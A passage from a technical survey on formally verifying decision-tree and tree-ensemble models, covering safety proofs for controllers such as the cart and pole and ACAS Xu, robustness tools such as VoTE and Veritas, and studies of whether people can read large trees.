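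A common method uses the hard test when the tree acts but treats it as a smooth S-shaped curve during the update, because the curve's slope shows which way to adjust the test. SYMPOL, a method that Sascha Marton and colleagues published in 2025, trains trees along these lines. It uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to adjust the thresholds, the choice of variable at each test and the leaf values together. Since the tree acts with hard tests throughout training, it avoids the loss that comes from converting a smooth model into a tree at the end.

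König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, used SYMPOL to train trees of depth seven. After 50 million simulator steps on the cart and pole, the trees averaged a return of 496 out of a possible 500. Gradient training doesn't guarantee finding the best tree, but a tree of depth seven can have 127 tests, far too many for an exhaustive search.

### Checking one decision, leaf by leaf

Once the tree exists, how it was made no longer matters. The slides accompanying *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) show a complete cart-and-pole tree with two tests. The tree uses only the pole's tilt (in radians, negative to the left) and how fast the pole is rotating.

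| Leaf | Lean | Rotation per second | Push the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.014 or less | any | left |
| 2 | above −0.014 | −0.201 or less | left |
| 3 | above −0.014 | above −0.201 | right |

As with the braking tree, one pass over the leaves is enough to check the property "if the pole leans right by at least 0.05 and isn't rotating left, push right". Only leaf 3 overlaps the region the property covers, and it pushes right, so the property holds. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of leaves.

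The same pass shows how much sensor error a decision can tolerate. At a lean of 0.05 with no rotation, the tree pushes right. Leaf 1 is 0.064 away in lean and leaf 2 is 0.201 away in rotation, so the decision stays the same as long as both measurements are off by less than 0.064. Bastani and colleagues ran this calculation on the 769-node Pong tree at five states, and each took just under 3 seconds. For a network they trained on the same game, the solver Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. Solvers have become much faster since 2018, so the gap is probably smaller now. The tree calculation could be faster too, because the study solved a linear program for every leaf, while the distance from a point to a box takes only a few subtractions.

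### Following a tree through time

Like the braking table, the four-leaf braking tree from the first section can cause a crash even though it provably brakes when the vehicle is near and fast. Suppose the tree decides once per second, braking slows the vehicle by 8 m/s each second, and the vehicle starts at 20 m/s, 60 to 70 m from the obstacle.

- At the start the tree carries on, so after one second the distance is between 40 and 50 m.
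- The 45 m threshold cuts this range in two. Vehicles below 45 m brake and end up 24 to 29 m away at 12 m/s. The others carry on to between 25 and 30 m, still at 20 m/s.
- The slowed vehicles are now under the tree's 18 m/s threshold, so they carry on until they are closer than 10 m. Two seconds later they are at most 5 m away and need 9 m to stop.
- The others brake and reach 9 to 14 m at 12 m/s. The 10 m threshold cuts this range again. Only those below 10 m brake in time.

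Of the vehicles that start between 60 and 70 m away, only those that start between 65 and 66 m away avoid the obstacle, and they miss it by less than a metre. Tracking the whole range at once shows this in a few steps.

Schilling and colleagues turned this procedure into an algorithm for systems that move continuously. In each control period, the algorithm passes the set of possible states down the tree, splitting the set only where a threshold runs through it. It then computes where each piece can go while its action stays fixed, using a polynomial plus an error margin wide enough to contain every true path. This covers the whole period, not just its end as the one-second checks in the backward search on ACAS Xu did. If a period adds no new states, the proof holds for all time.

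Verification becomes hard again when a tree controls a system over time. Schilling and colleagues prove that, even when the tree only selects the velocity at which the state moves, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system stays safe over unlimited time. With a time limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of checking one output of a ReLU network. A verifier that tracks the set of possible states may have to split each piece of it into one part per leaf at every step, so a tree with five leaves could produce up to 5^132, or about 10^92, pieces over 132 steps. In practice, most pieces fall entirely into one leaf, and no cut is needed when the leaves on both sides hold the same action. The number of times the set straddles a threshold therefore matters more than the size of the tree.

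The tests ran on a laptop:

| System | Tree nodes | Seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone following a path | 177 | 84 | reaches the goal inside its corridor |
| Cart and pole | 5 | 15 | balances for unlimited time |
| Two-link arm swinging up | 7 | 101 | reaches the target height |
| Two-link arm, second tree | 9 | 113 | reaches the target height |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 9 | 7 | reaches the top within 132 steps |

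The paper's text gives longer times for three of these: 6.5 minutes for the quadrotor, 40 seconds for the cart and pole and 16 seconds for the car. Even the longer quadrotor time is much shorter than the time earlier researchers needed for the original network. They had to split its starting states into 16 groups that took between 10 and 59 minutes each, or at least 2.7 hours in total. A general-purpose tool for systems that switch between modes got stuck on the cart and pole as soon as it had to cut a set.

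Schilling and colleagues acknowledge that these are easy control tasks. They could not verify a controller for a cart that has to swing the pole up from hanging. According to König and colleagues, earlier proofs for the climbing car, including this one, covered only 15 to 30 per cent of its standard starting positions.

### A proof as a training signal

Bastani and colleagues repaired a tree by hand after it failed its safety proof. They had copied a neural network into a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent. The tree scored a perfect 250, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavers and misses the ball. Either adding one test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. In each case, proving that the repaired system never loses took under 5 seconds.

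VESPA automates the repair. It tracks boxes of states through the tree as above, but in discrete steps like the simulator's. When a box leaves the safe region, VESPA traces it back ten steps and uses the resulting states as starting points for half of the next round of training. Then it tries the proof again. It rounds every bound outwards, so a proof also covers the rounding errors in VESPA's own arithmetic, which Reluplex could not guarantee.

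On the cart and pole, the goal was to prove safety for 200 steps from any standard starting position. The input trees were provably safe for 64 steps on average, and VESPA raised this to at least 93. Repeating the loop without the failed states reached 85. No run reached 200, and 40 of the 48 VESPA runs stopped because the verifier ran out of memory. Schilling and colleagues proved a five-node tree safe forever, which suggests that the obstacle is the number of cuts rather than the task, although the two studies used different angle limits and perhaps different starting states.

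Results were better on the climbing car. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA produced a tree within five rounds that provably reaches the top within 200 steps from every standard starting position, compared with 46 of 60 runs without the failed states.

A "safe" verdict from this method is a proof, but the boxes are slightly larger than the true sets of states, so an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. False alarms were rare for the car. When König and colleagues simulated the starting regions that lacked a proof, they found a real failure in 98.6 per cent of them. False alarms are harder to rule out for the cart and pole, where cutting the problematic starting box into 16 smaller ones extended the proof beyond the original failure in 16 of 21 cases.

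The study also shows that a high score is weak evidence of safety. König and colleagues extracted 21 cart-and-pole trees with VIPER, and none could be proved safe for 200 steps. Simulation found real failures in 20 of them. One high-scoring tree failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so an ordinary test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of finding a failure. The 2018 study had proved its own cart-and-pole tree safe for the first ten steps, using simplified equations of motion. A ten-step check would not have exposed failures in any of the high-scoring trees that König and colleagues examined.

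### Which model the proof is about

As with the braking tree and the two-unit network, a proof about a tree copied from a network doesn't cover the network. In the simplified Pong, the original network did not lose from the position where the tree lost, but Bastani and colleagues point out that it might lose from others nobody has found. The proof about the repaired tree is therefore useful only if that tree, rather than the network, plays the game.

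A copied tree can also inherit its teacher's faults. The same researchers wanted a controller that makes the cart and pole settle at their resting point, as well as keeping the pole up. The network and the tree copied from it both had perfect scores, but neither met this requirement. The researchers had to copy a different teacher, a controller from classical control theory with its own stability guarantee.

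In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried to transfer proofs from trees back to networks. Their five simulated drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages and have to capture three targets within 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal fitted one tree per drone to 100,000 recorded decisions. The earlier *MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents but did not include messages between them.

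A tree that received only the drone's 14 raw measurements matched the network's action 78.2 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore computed 50 features for it, such as the distance to the nearest target and the codes of the messages received, and the match rate rose to 97.9 per cent. That tree had a depth of 15 and about 1,800 leaves, while a tree with a depth of 20 had about 4,200 leaves and a match rate of 98.3 per cent.

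They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems that involve chance. PRISM checked 18 properties in 52 minutes, and 16 met their thresholds, including all five safety properties. The probability of a collision was 0.3 per cent, against a limit of 1 per cent. The two properties that missed their thresholds were the probability of capturing all three targets in time (43.8 per cent, with 50 required) and the probability of the drones dividing up their roles (68.8 per cent, with 75 required).

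Instead of the tree itself, PRISM checked a model in which the drone sometimes takes a random action at each leaf, to stand in for cases where the tree and the network disagree. The checks also look at two drones at a time and replace the others with random movement estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal say that these steps don't guarantee a cautious answer. They also wrongly conclude that, for seven drones, the collision probability stays well below 1 per cent even with their worst-case estimation error of 1.68 percentage points. Adding that error to their estimate of 0.41 per cent gives about 2.1 per cent.

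The result also does not transfer to the networks by proof. If tree and network disagree in a share ε of decisions, the chance that they disagree at least once in H steps is at most H × ε, so the network's collision probability is at most the tree's plus H × ε. With 200 steps and 2.1 per cent disagreement, that limit is above 4, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. To keep the total under 1 per cent, the two would have to disagree less than once in about 28,000 decisions. Farooq and Iqbal instead simulated the networks for 10,000 runs and found a collision rate of 0.2 per cent. This is good evidence about the networks, but the same test could have been run without a tree.

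If a tree and a network compute the same function, a proof about one also holds for the other. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts the network exactly into a tree instead of imitating it. However, the tests in such a tree generally compare weighted sums of the inputs with a threshold, so its leaves are no longer boxes and the simple checks above don't apply.

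### What deploying the tree costs

If the tree itself must be deployed, its own performance matters, and the network's score is only a benchmark. The studies that trained a tree to copy a network report the following results.

| Task | Tree nodes | Network's score | Tree's score | Proof about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 | 21.0 | 21.0 | tolerance to input errors at five states |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | never loses, after the repair |
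| Cart and pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | pole stays up for ten steps, simplified equations |
| Half-cheetah (simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 | none |
| Five drones, all targets captured | about 3,600 per drone | 48.2% | 43.8% | none for the tree itself |

Scores on those three tasks are capped, so the perfect results can't show whether the network was better by some finer measure. Half-cheetah has no maximum score, and there the tree did 4 per cent worse than the network and had almost 10,000 nodes.

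The drone study reports no return for drones controlled by the trees. The 43.8 per cent comes from the PRISM model, though removing the model's random actions changed figures of this kind by less than 0.3 points. The networks' own 48.2 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 73.8 per cent task success the study reports elsewhere. The trees choose only the drone's movement, so a drone without the network would need another way to compose its messages. Schilling and colleagues verify trees copied from networks, but their main results don't compare the trees' performance with the networks'.

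The loss to measure for VESPA's trees is any drop in return from training them for a proof, because they were not copied from another controller. Average return rose from 84 to 92 on the climbing car but fell from 496 to 423, or 15 per cent, on the cart and pole. The median there was still 492, so a minority of trees that did much worse accounts for most of the loss. König and colleagues suspect the cause was that training runs ended at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps.

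## Checking tree ensembles

When one tree isn't accurate enough, people usually train many trees and add up their outputs. A random forest trains each tree on a random part of the data and averages the results. Gradient boosting trains the trees one after another, so that each corrects errors left by those before it. Both methods produce sums of trees, so the same tools can check them. But adding trees makes checking difficult for the same reason it is difficult for networks, because the number of leaf combinations multiplies with every tree.

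### Three trees with four leaves each

Suppose the braking vehicle adds up the outputs of three trees and brakes when the total is positive. Each tree compares the distance with one threshold and the speed with another, so it has four leaves.

| Tree | Thresholds | Closer, faster | Closer, slower | Farther, faster | Farther, slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m, 15 m/s | 4 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
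| 2 | 20 m, 25 m/s | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 60 m, 10 m/s | 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to pick one leaf from each tree, but most are impossible. For example, no obstacle is both closer than 20 m (Tree 2) and farther than 30 m (Tree 1). The three distance thresholds divide distance into four intervals, and the three speed thresholds divide speed into four, so only 4 × 4 = 16 combinations can occur.

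The property "if near and fast, brake" covers distances below 40 m and speeds above 20 m/s. Inputs in that region can reach two leaves of Tree 1, all four of Tree 2 and one of Tree 3, which makes eight combinations. The two combinations with totals of −2 and 0 are impossible. The other six have totals of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, so the property holds.

Twenty trees of this kind would have about a trillion combinations of leaves, but at most 21 × 21 = 441 of them could occur. This reduction depends on the trees testing the same inputs. If each tree tested two inputs of its own, the leaf reached in one tree would not rule out any leaf in another, and all trillion combinations could occur.

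An ensemble is equivalent to a lookup table with an uneven grid, whose lines are the trees' thresholds. The grid may be small enough to search when there are few inputs, but with hundreds of inputs it is far too large.

### Why the general problem is hard

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input gives an ensemble a positive total. Like the proof for neural networks in *Reluplex*, this one encodes the logic problem 3-SAT. Each clause becomes a tree with three tests and four leaves. The leaf reached when the clause is false holds minus the number of clauses, and the other three leaves hold 1. With 13 clauses, an input that makes every clause true scores 13. One false clause lowers the total to 12 − 13 = −1, and more lower it further. Some input therefore gives a positive total exactly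 when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

Trees with four leaves are enough for this proof, but the proof needs one input per puzzle variable. If the number of inputs stays at six, doubling the number of thresholds on each input multiplies the number of grid cells by at most 64. This growth is steep but not exponential in the number of trees.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes a graph that Chen and colleagues had introduced the year before. Each leaf covers a box of inputs and is a node in the graph, and an edge joins two nodes if their boxes overlap. A set of leaves, one from each tree, can be reached by the same input if every pair in the set is joined. Checking pairs is enough because the leaves are boxes. If every two intervals on an axis overlap, the highest lower end lies below the lowest upper end, so all the intervals share a stretch,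 and this holds for each axis separately. Checking pairs is not enough for the tilted pieces of a ReLU network, because three of them can overlap in pairs without sharing a point.

### Cutting the input space with VoTE

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, introduced VoTE, a tool that goes through the combinations of leaves one tree at a time. It follows a path to a leaf in the first tree, then in the second, and so on, shrinking the box of possible inputs at every test. If the box becomes empty, VoTE abandons that branch without going through the remaining trees. It also tries the smaller side of each cut first, because small boxes become empty sooner. On the random forests in the study, this ordering made VoTE 1.4 to 11 times faster than always trying the left side first.

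One test problem was to predict from six inputs whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. For each of 3,000 test cases, VoTE checked whether the prediction stays correct when every input changes by up to 0.05 on its normalised scale.

| Ensemble | Accuracy | Cases that stay correct | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 20 trees of depth 10 | 90.4% | 48.9% | 56 seconds |
| Forest, 25 trees of depth 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 42 minutes |
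| The same, trained on noisy data | 93.7% | 32.7% | 14.8 hours |
| Boosted, 20 trees of depth 5 | 93.4% | 44.5% | 1 second |
| Boosted, 25 trees of depth 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 8.5 minutes |

The low percentages come from the models rather than the tool, and some changes are unavoidable because a few test cases lie close to the true boundary between a collision and a miss. Images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs, were much harder. VoTE could list every possible combination for four trees of depth 10, but with five trees it had not finished when the researchers stopped it after 72 hours.

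A newer version of VoTE first tries a rough bound and splits the input space only where that bound is inconclusive. In the braking example, it would add up the lowest leaf that the near-and-fast region reaches in each tree, which gives −1 − 2 + 1 = −2. This is inconclusive, so it splits the region along Tree 1. Below 30 m, the lowest total is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. From 30 m on, Tree 2's leaves for distances below 20 m are ruled out, so the lowest total is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Checking these two pieces proves the property, whereas listing the combinations took six. Starting with Tree 2 would have taken four pieces, but VoTE takes the trees in the order the model file lists them.

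Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, ran this version on digit classifiers and allowed every pixel to change by one brightness step. For a forest of 75 trees of depth 5, VoTE took 2.2 hours on one processor core. It left 84 images unresolved at a limit of 60 seconds each, and these took up almost two thirds of the time. VoTE only has to store one path through the trees, so it used 68 MB of memory, compared with 51 GB for the rival tool Silva. On 32 cores the run took five minutes and left 95 images unresolved.

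Boosted ensembles were much easier to verify than forests. VoTE checked a boosted model with 50 trees of depth 10 in 2 seconds, but it needed 68 minutes for a forest of the same size and left 20 images unresolved. Boosting may not be the only reason, because the boosted models came from CatBoost, which by default uses the same test at every node of a level. With that setting, its 50 trees contain at most 500 different tests, while an ordinary forest of that size can contain about 51,000. Still, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also found boosted ensembles easier to verify than forests, though its models differed in depth and number of trees as well.

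### Searching from both sides with Veritas

VoTE gives a result only after processing every piece. Devos and colleagues built Veritas to produce useful bounds at any point in its run. Veritas searches for the highest or lowest total the ensemble can reach, always continuing with the most extreme candidate.

To find the lowest total in the near-and-fast region, Veritas starts from the rough bound of −2. For each leaf of Tree 1, it then adds the lowest overlapping leaf from each remaining tree. This gives 3 for the leaf below 30 m and 1 for the other. No total in the region can therefore be below 1, which proves the property after one step. To find the exact minimum, Veritas continues from the candidate with 1, adds leaves from Trees 2 and 3, and reaches a complete combination with a total of 1, for obstacles 30 to 40 m away and speeds between 20 and 25 m/s.

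On a large ensemble, the bound may take a long time to reach the true value. Veritas therefore also gives less weight to the estimates for the remaining trees, which drives the search quickly towards complete combinations. Each complete combination corresponds to real inputs and their exact total. An input whose total violates the property is a counterexample, while a guaranteed bound that satisfies the property proves that it holds. If time runs out before the search finds either, the engineer still knows the range in which the true extreme lies.

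Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with MERGE, the method by Chen and colleagues, which combines trees in pairs and tightens its bound only after each full round. They generated 2,160 random problems on each of four data sets, with 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8, and allowed 30 seconds and 4 GB for each problem. Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often. The gap between its two bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95 per cent of problems on three of the data sets and in 69 per cent on the fourth. A gap of half the upper bound is enough only when the required limit is far from the true extreme.

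Checking a tree ensemble's behaviour near a single input is easier because nearby inputs can reach only a few of the leaves. For a digit classifier with 50 boosted trees of depth 5, Veritas proved, in 99 per cent of cases, the exact distance from an image to the nearest one classified as a chosen wrong digit.

### Translating the trees for a solver

General-purpose solvers can also check an ensemble, once a program has translated the trees into the solver's input format. Kantchelian and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear formula with some variables restricted to whole numbers. In the braking example, one variable is 1 if the distance is below 20 m and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for 30 m. Requiring the first to be no larger than the second excludes the impossible case of a distance below 20 m but not below 30 m. Each leaf also has a variable,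 and further constraints ensure that, in each tree, only the variable for the leaf reached by the tests is 1. The total is then a weighted sum of leaf variables, and the solver can look for the smallest input change that flips the decision.

Sato, Kuruma and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges*, used Z3, a solver that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. They wrote each path through a tree as an implication, such as "if the distance is below 30 m and the speed is above 15 m/s, Tree 1 gives 4". They then added an equation for the sum of the trees' outputs and the negation of the property to be checked. If no input satisfies the whole formula, the property holds.

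The example ensemble predicted house prices from seven inputs with 100 trees of depth 3. The solver Z3 proved in about a second that no predicted price reaches 10 million. It also found counterexamples to two other properties, namely houses priced at 50,000 or less, and houses with a living room size of at least 7,000 priced below 500,000. The method then widens a box around each counterexample until the boxes contain every violation. An input filter can divert anything inside the boxes to separate software, though this also diverts some inputs that the ensemble handles correctly. Finding the boxes for the living-room property took 18 minutes and 822 calls to Z3.

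The times rose steeply with the size of the ensemble. The proof about 10 million took 20 hours with 320 trees of depth 3, and 15 hours with 100 trees of depth 14. Mapping the violations of the other two properties took 10 to 100 times longer with each extra level of tree depth. Sato and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 trees with a depth below 5. The number of inputs mattered less, perhaps because the formula's length depends on the trees and not on how many inputs they use.

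Researchers still use this approach. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses Z3 to check whether models of sideways ground movement obey physical requirements. It mentions a framework that combines both kinds of solver and handles ensembles of 800 trees. That framework tests sensitivity, or whether changing a few chosen inputs can change the decision. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) develops a symbolic method for measuring sensitivity. The 2025 study of robust trees reports that verifying robustness to small input changes takes between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the data set, and that the time grows exponentially with model size.

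Several studies suggest that training for robustness makes an ensemble harder to check. In the vehicle problem, training on noisy data kept three percentage points more of the cases correct but made verification 21 times slower. In the 2025 study, the models that were fastest to verify were also less robust. Kantchelian and colleagues could solve a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 exactly. After they retrained it with 1,000 trees of depth 6 on images altered to fool it, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core computer. The retrained model withstood changes to a few pixels better, but small changes spread over many pixels fooled it more easily. Training can instead restrict the trees so that checking stays fast.

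### ACAS Xu as an ensemble

In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani replaced the 45 public ACAS Xu networks with 45 boosted ensembles, each of 200 trees of depth 10. The table used to train the networks wasn't public, so they ran each network on two million random inputs and recorded its advisory. They replaced any sample that violated one of the ten properties from *Reluplex*. They trained the ensembles on half the samples, and the ensembles matched the networks on more than 95 per cent of the rest.

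| Property | Networks in 2017 | Ensembles in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | holds for 41, 4 timed out | holds for 45 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | fails for 35 of 36 | holds for 36, fails for 4 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder straight ahead: not "clear of conflict" | hold for 42 each | hold for 42 each |
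| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | holds | holds |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | holds | fails |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timed out | fails |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | fails | holds |
| 9. Intruder near, previous weak right: strong left | holds | fails |
| 10. Intruder far away, different network: "clear of conflict" | holds | holds |

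Most checks took about a second per ensemble on one processor core. Property 7 took half a minute and property 8 took ten minutes. Reluplex had taken 11 hours to refute property 8 on the neural network.

The ensembles violated four properties even though no training sample violated them. A million samples spread over five inputs are about as dense as a grid with 16 values per input, so a property that covers a small region may have had few samples in that region. An ensemble therefore needs to be checked even when its training data contains no violations.

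Some of the passes are weaker evidence than they seem. The ensembles learned only which advisory to choose, so their scores are not on the networks' scale. Property 1 limits the size of a score, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani do not explain how they adapted it. If they kept the networks' limit, the ensembles may satisfy it trivially. The counts for property 2 add up to 40, although the property applied to 36 networks in 2017, so one of the counts may be wrong.

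The ensembles would also be a poor replacement for the networks in an aircraft. With up to 1,024 leaves per tree and one score per advisory in each leaf, the 45 ensembles hold up to 46 million numbers. At four bytes each, these take up to 184 MB, compared with 2.4 MB for the networks and the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues considered small enough. The ensembles' errors also add to those the networks make in imitating the table.

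### Ensembles against networks

Ensembles are easier to check than networks when there are few inputs and the property concerns one decision. If CatBoost used only one test per level of each tree, each ACAS Xu ensemble has at most 2,000 thresholds over five inputs. These thresholds divide the input space into at most 401^5, or about 10^13, cells, compared with an upper limit of about 10^38 on/off patterns for an ACAS Xu network. Verification tools don't visit all of these pieces for either model, but the ensemble's pieces are also simpler to intersect because they are boxes.

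Better tools for checking neural networks have removed most of the practical advantage of tree ensembles on ACAS Xu. In 2026, three of these tools, running on a graphics processor, settled every check on the networks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. VoTE's speed is still impressive for a single core, but the ten minutes it took on property 8 would have exceeded that limit.

Ensembles still have an advantage in how their arithmetic can be checked. Within one cell, the software always adds the same stored numbers in the same order, so running the deployed program once gives its exact output for the whole cell, including rounding. VoTE uses the same 32-bit numbers and order of additions as the libraries that trained the models. A solver that calculates with exact fractions may not match the program's rounding, and a proof that relies on bounds over many cells may not account for it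 either, unless it leaves a margin.

With hundreds of inputs, tree ensembles are not reliably easier to check than neural networks. Checking either is NP-complete, and a tool can fail on some images with a forest of only 50 trees. A model that is easier to check can also still fail the check. Kantchelian and colleagues trained several models to tell handwritten twos from sixes, and the ensembles and a small neural network all had error rates of 0.20 to 0.25 per cent. Of the models tested, the ensembles needed the smallest changes to the image to flip their answers. The comparison favours the neural network, because the solver found the true minimum change for the ensembles, while the network was tested only with a gradient-based attack that may have missed smaller changes. But the ensembles were also less robust than a simple network of another type, for which the solver could find the true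 minimum.

None of these studies measures how long good tools take to check the same property on a tree ensemble and a neural network of equal accuracy. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani pointed out in 2019 that no established benchmark allowed such a comparison. Their later ACAS Xu experiment comes closest to one.

A tree ensemble is harder to verify in a closed loop than a single tree. At every time step, the verifier has to search the combinations of leaves again to find where the chosen action changes within the set of possible states. Rounding the inputs to a grid avoids that search, so the backward method that Bak and Tran used on the ACAS Xu networks would work for ensembles too.

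## Whether people can read large trees and ensembles

A tree or an ensemble can be easy for a program to check but unreadable to people. A model is checkable if a program can quickly answer questions about it, such as whether any input in a region produces the wrong output. It is readable if a person who has the whole model can predict its output or notice when the output is wrong.

The drone trees that Farooq and Iqbal fitted have about 1,800 leaves each. A program can go through them in a fraction of a second, but a person who spent 15 seconds on each leaf would need seven and a half hours per drone and would remember few of the rules at the end. A computer can check the C code for the ACAS Xu decision diagrams against every table entry in under an hour, but someone reading its 1.5 million lines at one per second, eight hours a day, would need 52 days. Some programs are easy for people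 to read but hard for computers to check, such as the ten-line program whose loop no automatic prover can verify.

### How size affects readability

Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that no type of model is readable by nature. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. For a decision tree, this could mean working through the whole tree or only the path from its root to one leaf. The whole tree can grow much faster than the path, because an extra level adds one test to each path but can double the number of leaves.

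When a decision tree of depth 15 controls a drone, a person can predict the drone's move in one situation with at most 15 comparisons, which takes about a minute. To find out whether the drone ever flies towards a nearby teammate, they have to look through all 1,800 leaves. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) draws the same distinction between the number of leaves, which is the number of rules in the tree, and the depth, which limits how many conditions a person has to check for one case.

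Lipton concludes that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The two-unit braking network is much easier to understand than a drone tree. He admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. People can argue about whether 20 leaves or 200 is too many, but few would dispute that 1.5 million lines is.

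Researchers who want readable trees limit their size. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) caps the depth at six, which allows up to 63 tests. In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) count a tree as explainable if it has at most 15 nodes (seven tests and eight leaves). *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) justifies such limits by saying that people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two. A depth limit of six therefore keeps each decision readable, since its path has at most six tests, but not the whole tree, which can have 63.

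Obscure inputs can also make a tree hard to read. Lipton describes a kind of transparency in which every input and every calculation has a meaning that a person can state, and says highly engineered inputs rule this out. Farooq and Iqbal's trees use 50 computed features. "Distance to the nearest target" is clear, but a test on the code of a message that another drone's network sent may mean nothing to a reader. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, accept that a larger tree with understandable attributes could be more readable than a smaller one without them.

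### Experiments with people

Researchers often test readability by giving people a model and an input and asking what the model will do. In *ReShap* (2026), for example, 50 people look at situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man next to a decision tree and infer the tree's move, in four trials each. This only requires following one path, which can be easy even in a large tree, so it doesn't show whether a person would notice a bad rule.

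Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran randomised, pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people, testing separately whether they could predict a model's output and whether they could spot its errors. The models behaved identically, and the researchers varied only how many input features a model had and whether people could see its workings or just its output. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

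The last result weakens the argument that readable models help people catch errors. However, the participants were like users who accept or override one prediction at a time. An engineer reviewing a controller before installation has more time and can compare its rules with the physics of the vehicle. The result is therefore a stronger argument against showing pilots a decision tree beside every advisory than against giving one to a certification authority.

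*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports a later experiment in which people predicted an AI's decisions about artificial time series. Highlights marked the part of each curve that supposedly determined the decision. Moving the highlights a moderate distance from the correct part made the predictions worse, and moving them further changed little. Even fully correct highlights did not ensure accurate predictions. A tree is always a fully correct explanation of its own decisions, so if this result carries over from highlights to trees, correctness alone won't make a tree useful to its readers.

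None of these three experiments varied the size of a tree. The limits of six levels and 15 nodes are based on judgement and general findings about memory. Ringer and Tokic say user studies are still needed to find out which measures of size match human understanding.

### Explaining a single decision

A person who can't read a whole model can still use a program to explain one of the model's decisions. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study how hard these explanations are to compute. They follow Barceló and colleagues (2020) in calling a model interpretable if a program can explain its decisions efficiently. This is a form of the machine test, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the explanations.

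The table below lists the five kinds of question in the study. The example is the four-leaf braking tree from the first section, which outputs "brake" for an obstacle at 5 m and a speed of 30 m/s.

| Question | Answer in the example | One tree | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do certain inputs fix the output, whatever the others are? | Yes, the distance does | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest number of inputs whose change can alter the output? | One, the distance | fast | NP-complete |
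| What is the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output? | The distance alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how often does the output stay the same? | With speed fixed, for 56% of distances | fast | #P-complete |
| How much did each input contribute (its Shapley value)? | Distance 0.54, speed 0.10 | fast | #P-hard |

An input's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known. In the example, distance and speed are independent, and all distances up to 80 m and all speeds up to 40 m/s are equally likely. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. The coNP-complete problems are the counterparts of the NP-complete ones in which the task is to show that no solution exists. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete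 problems are harder still, and that #P, which covers problems of counting solutions, is harder again.

For a single tree, a program can answer the first question by fixing the given inputs and checking every leaf that remains reachable. If all of these leaves hold the same output, the inputs are enough. For an ensemble, the program has to consider combinations of leaves. All five questions are as hard to answer for a single ReLU network as for an ensemble. Bassan and colleagues show that combining several networks adds no difficulty of this kind, because they can be merged into one.

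These are worst-case results, so a solver may still do well on a particular model. Veritas did well on the digit classifier with a question closely related to the second one, how far away the nearest misclassified image is.

### Many small trees and a few large ones

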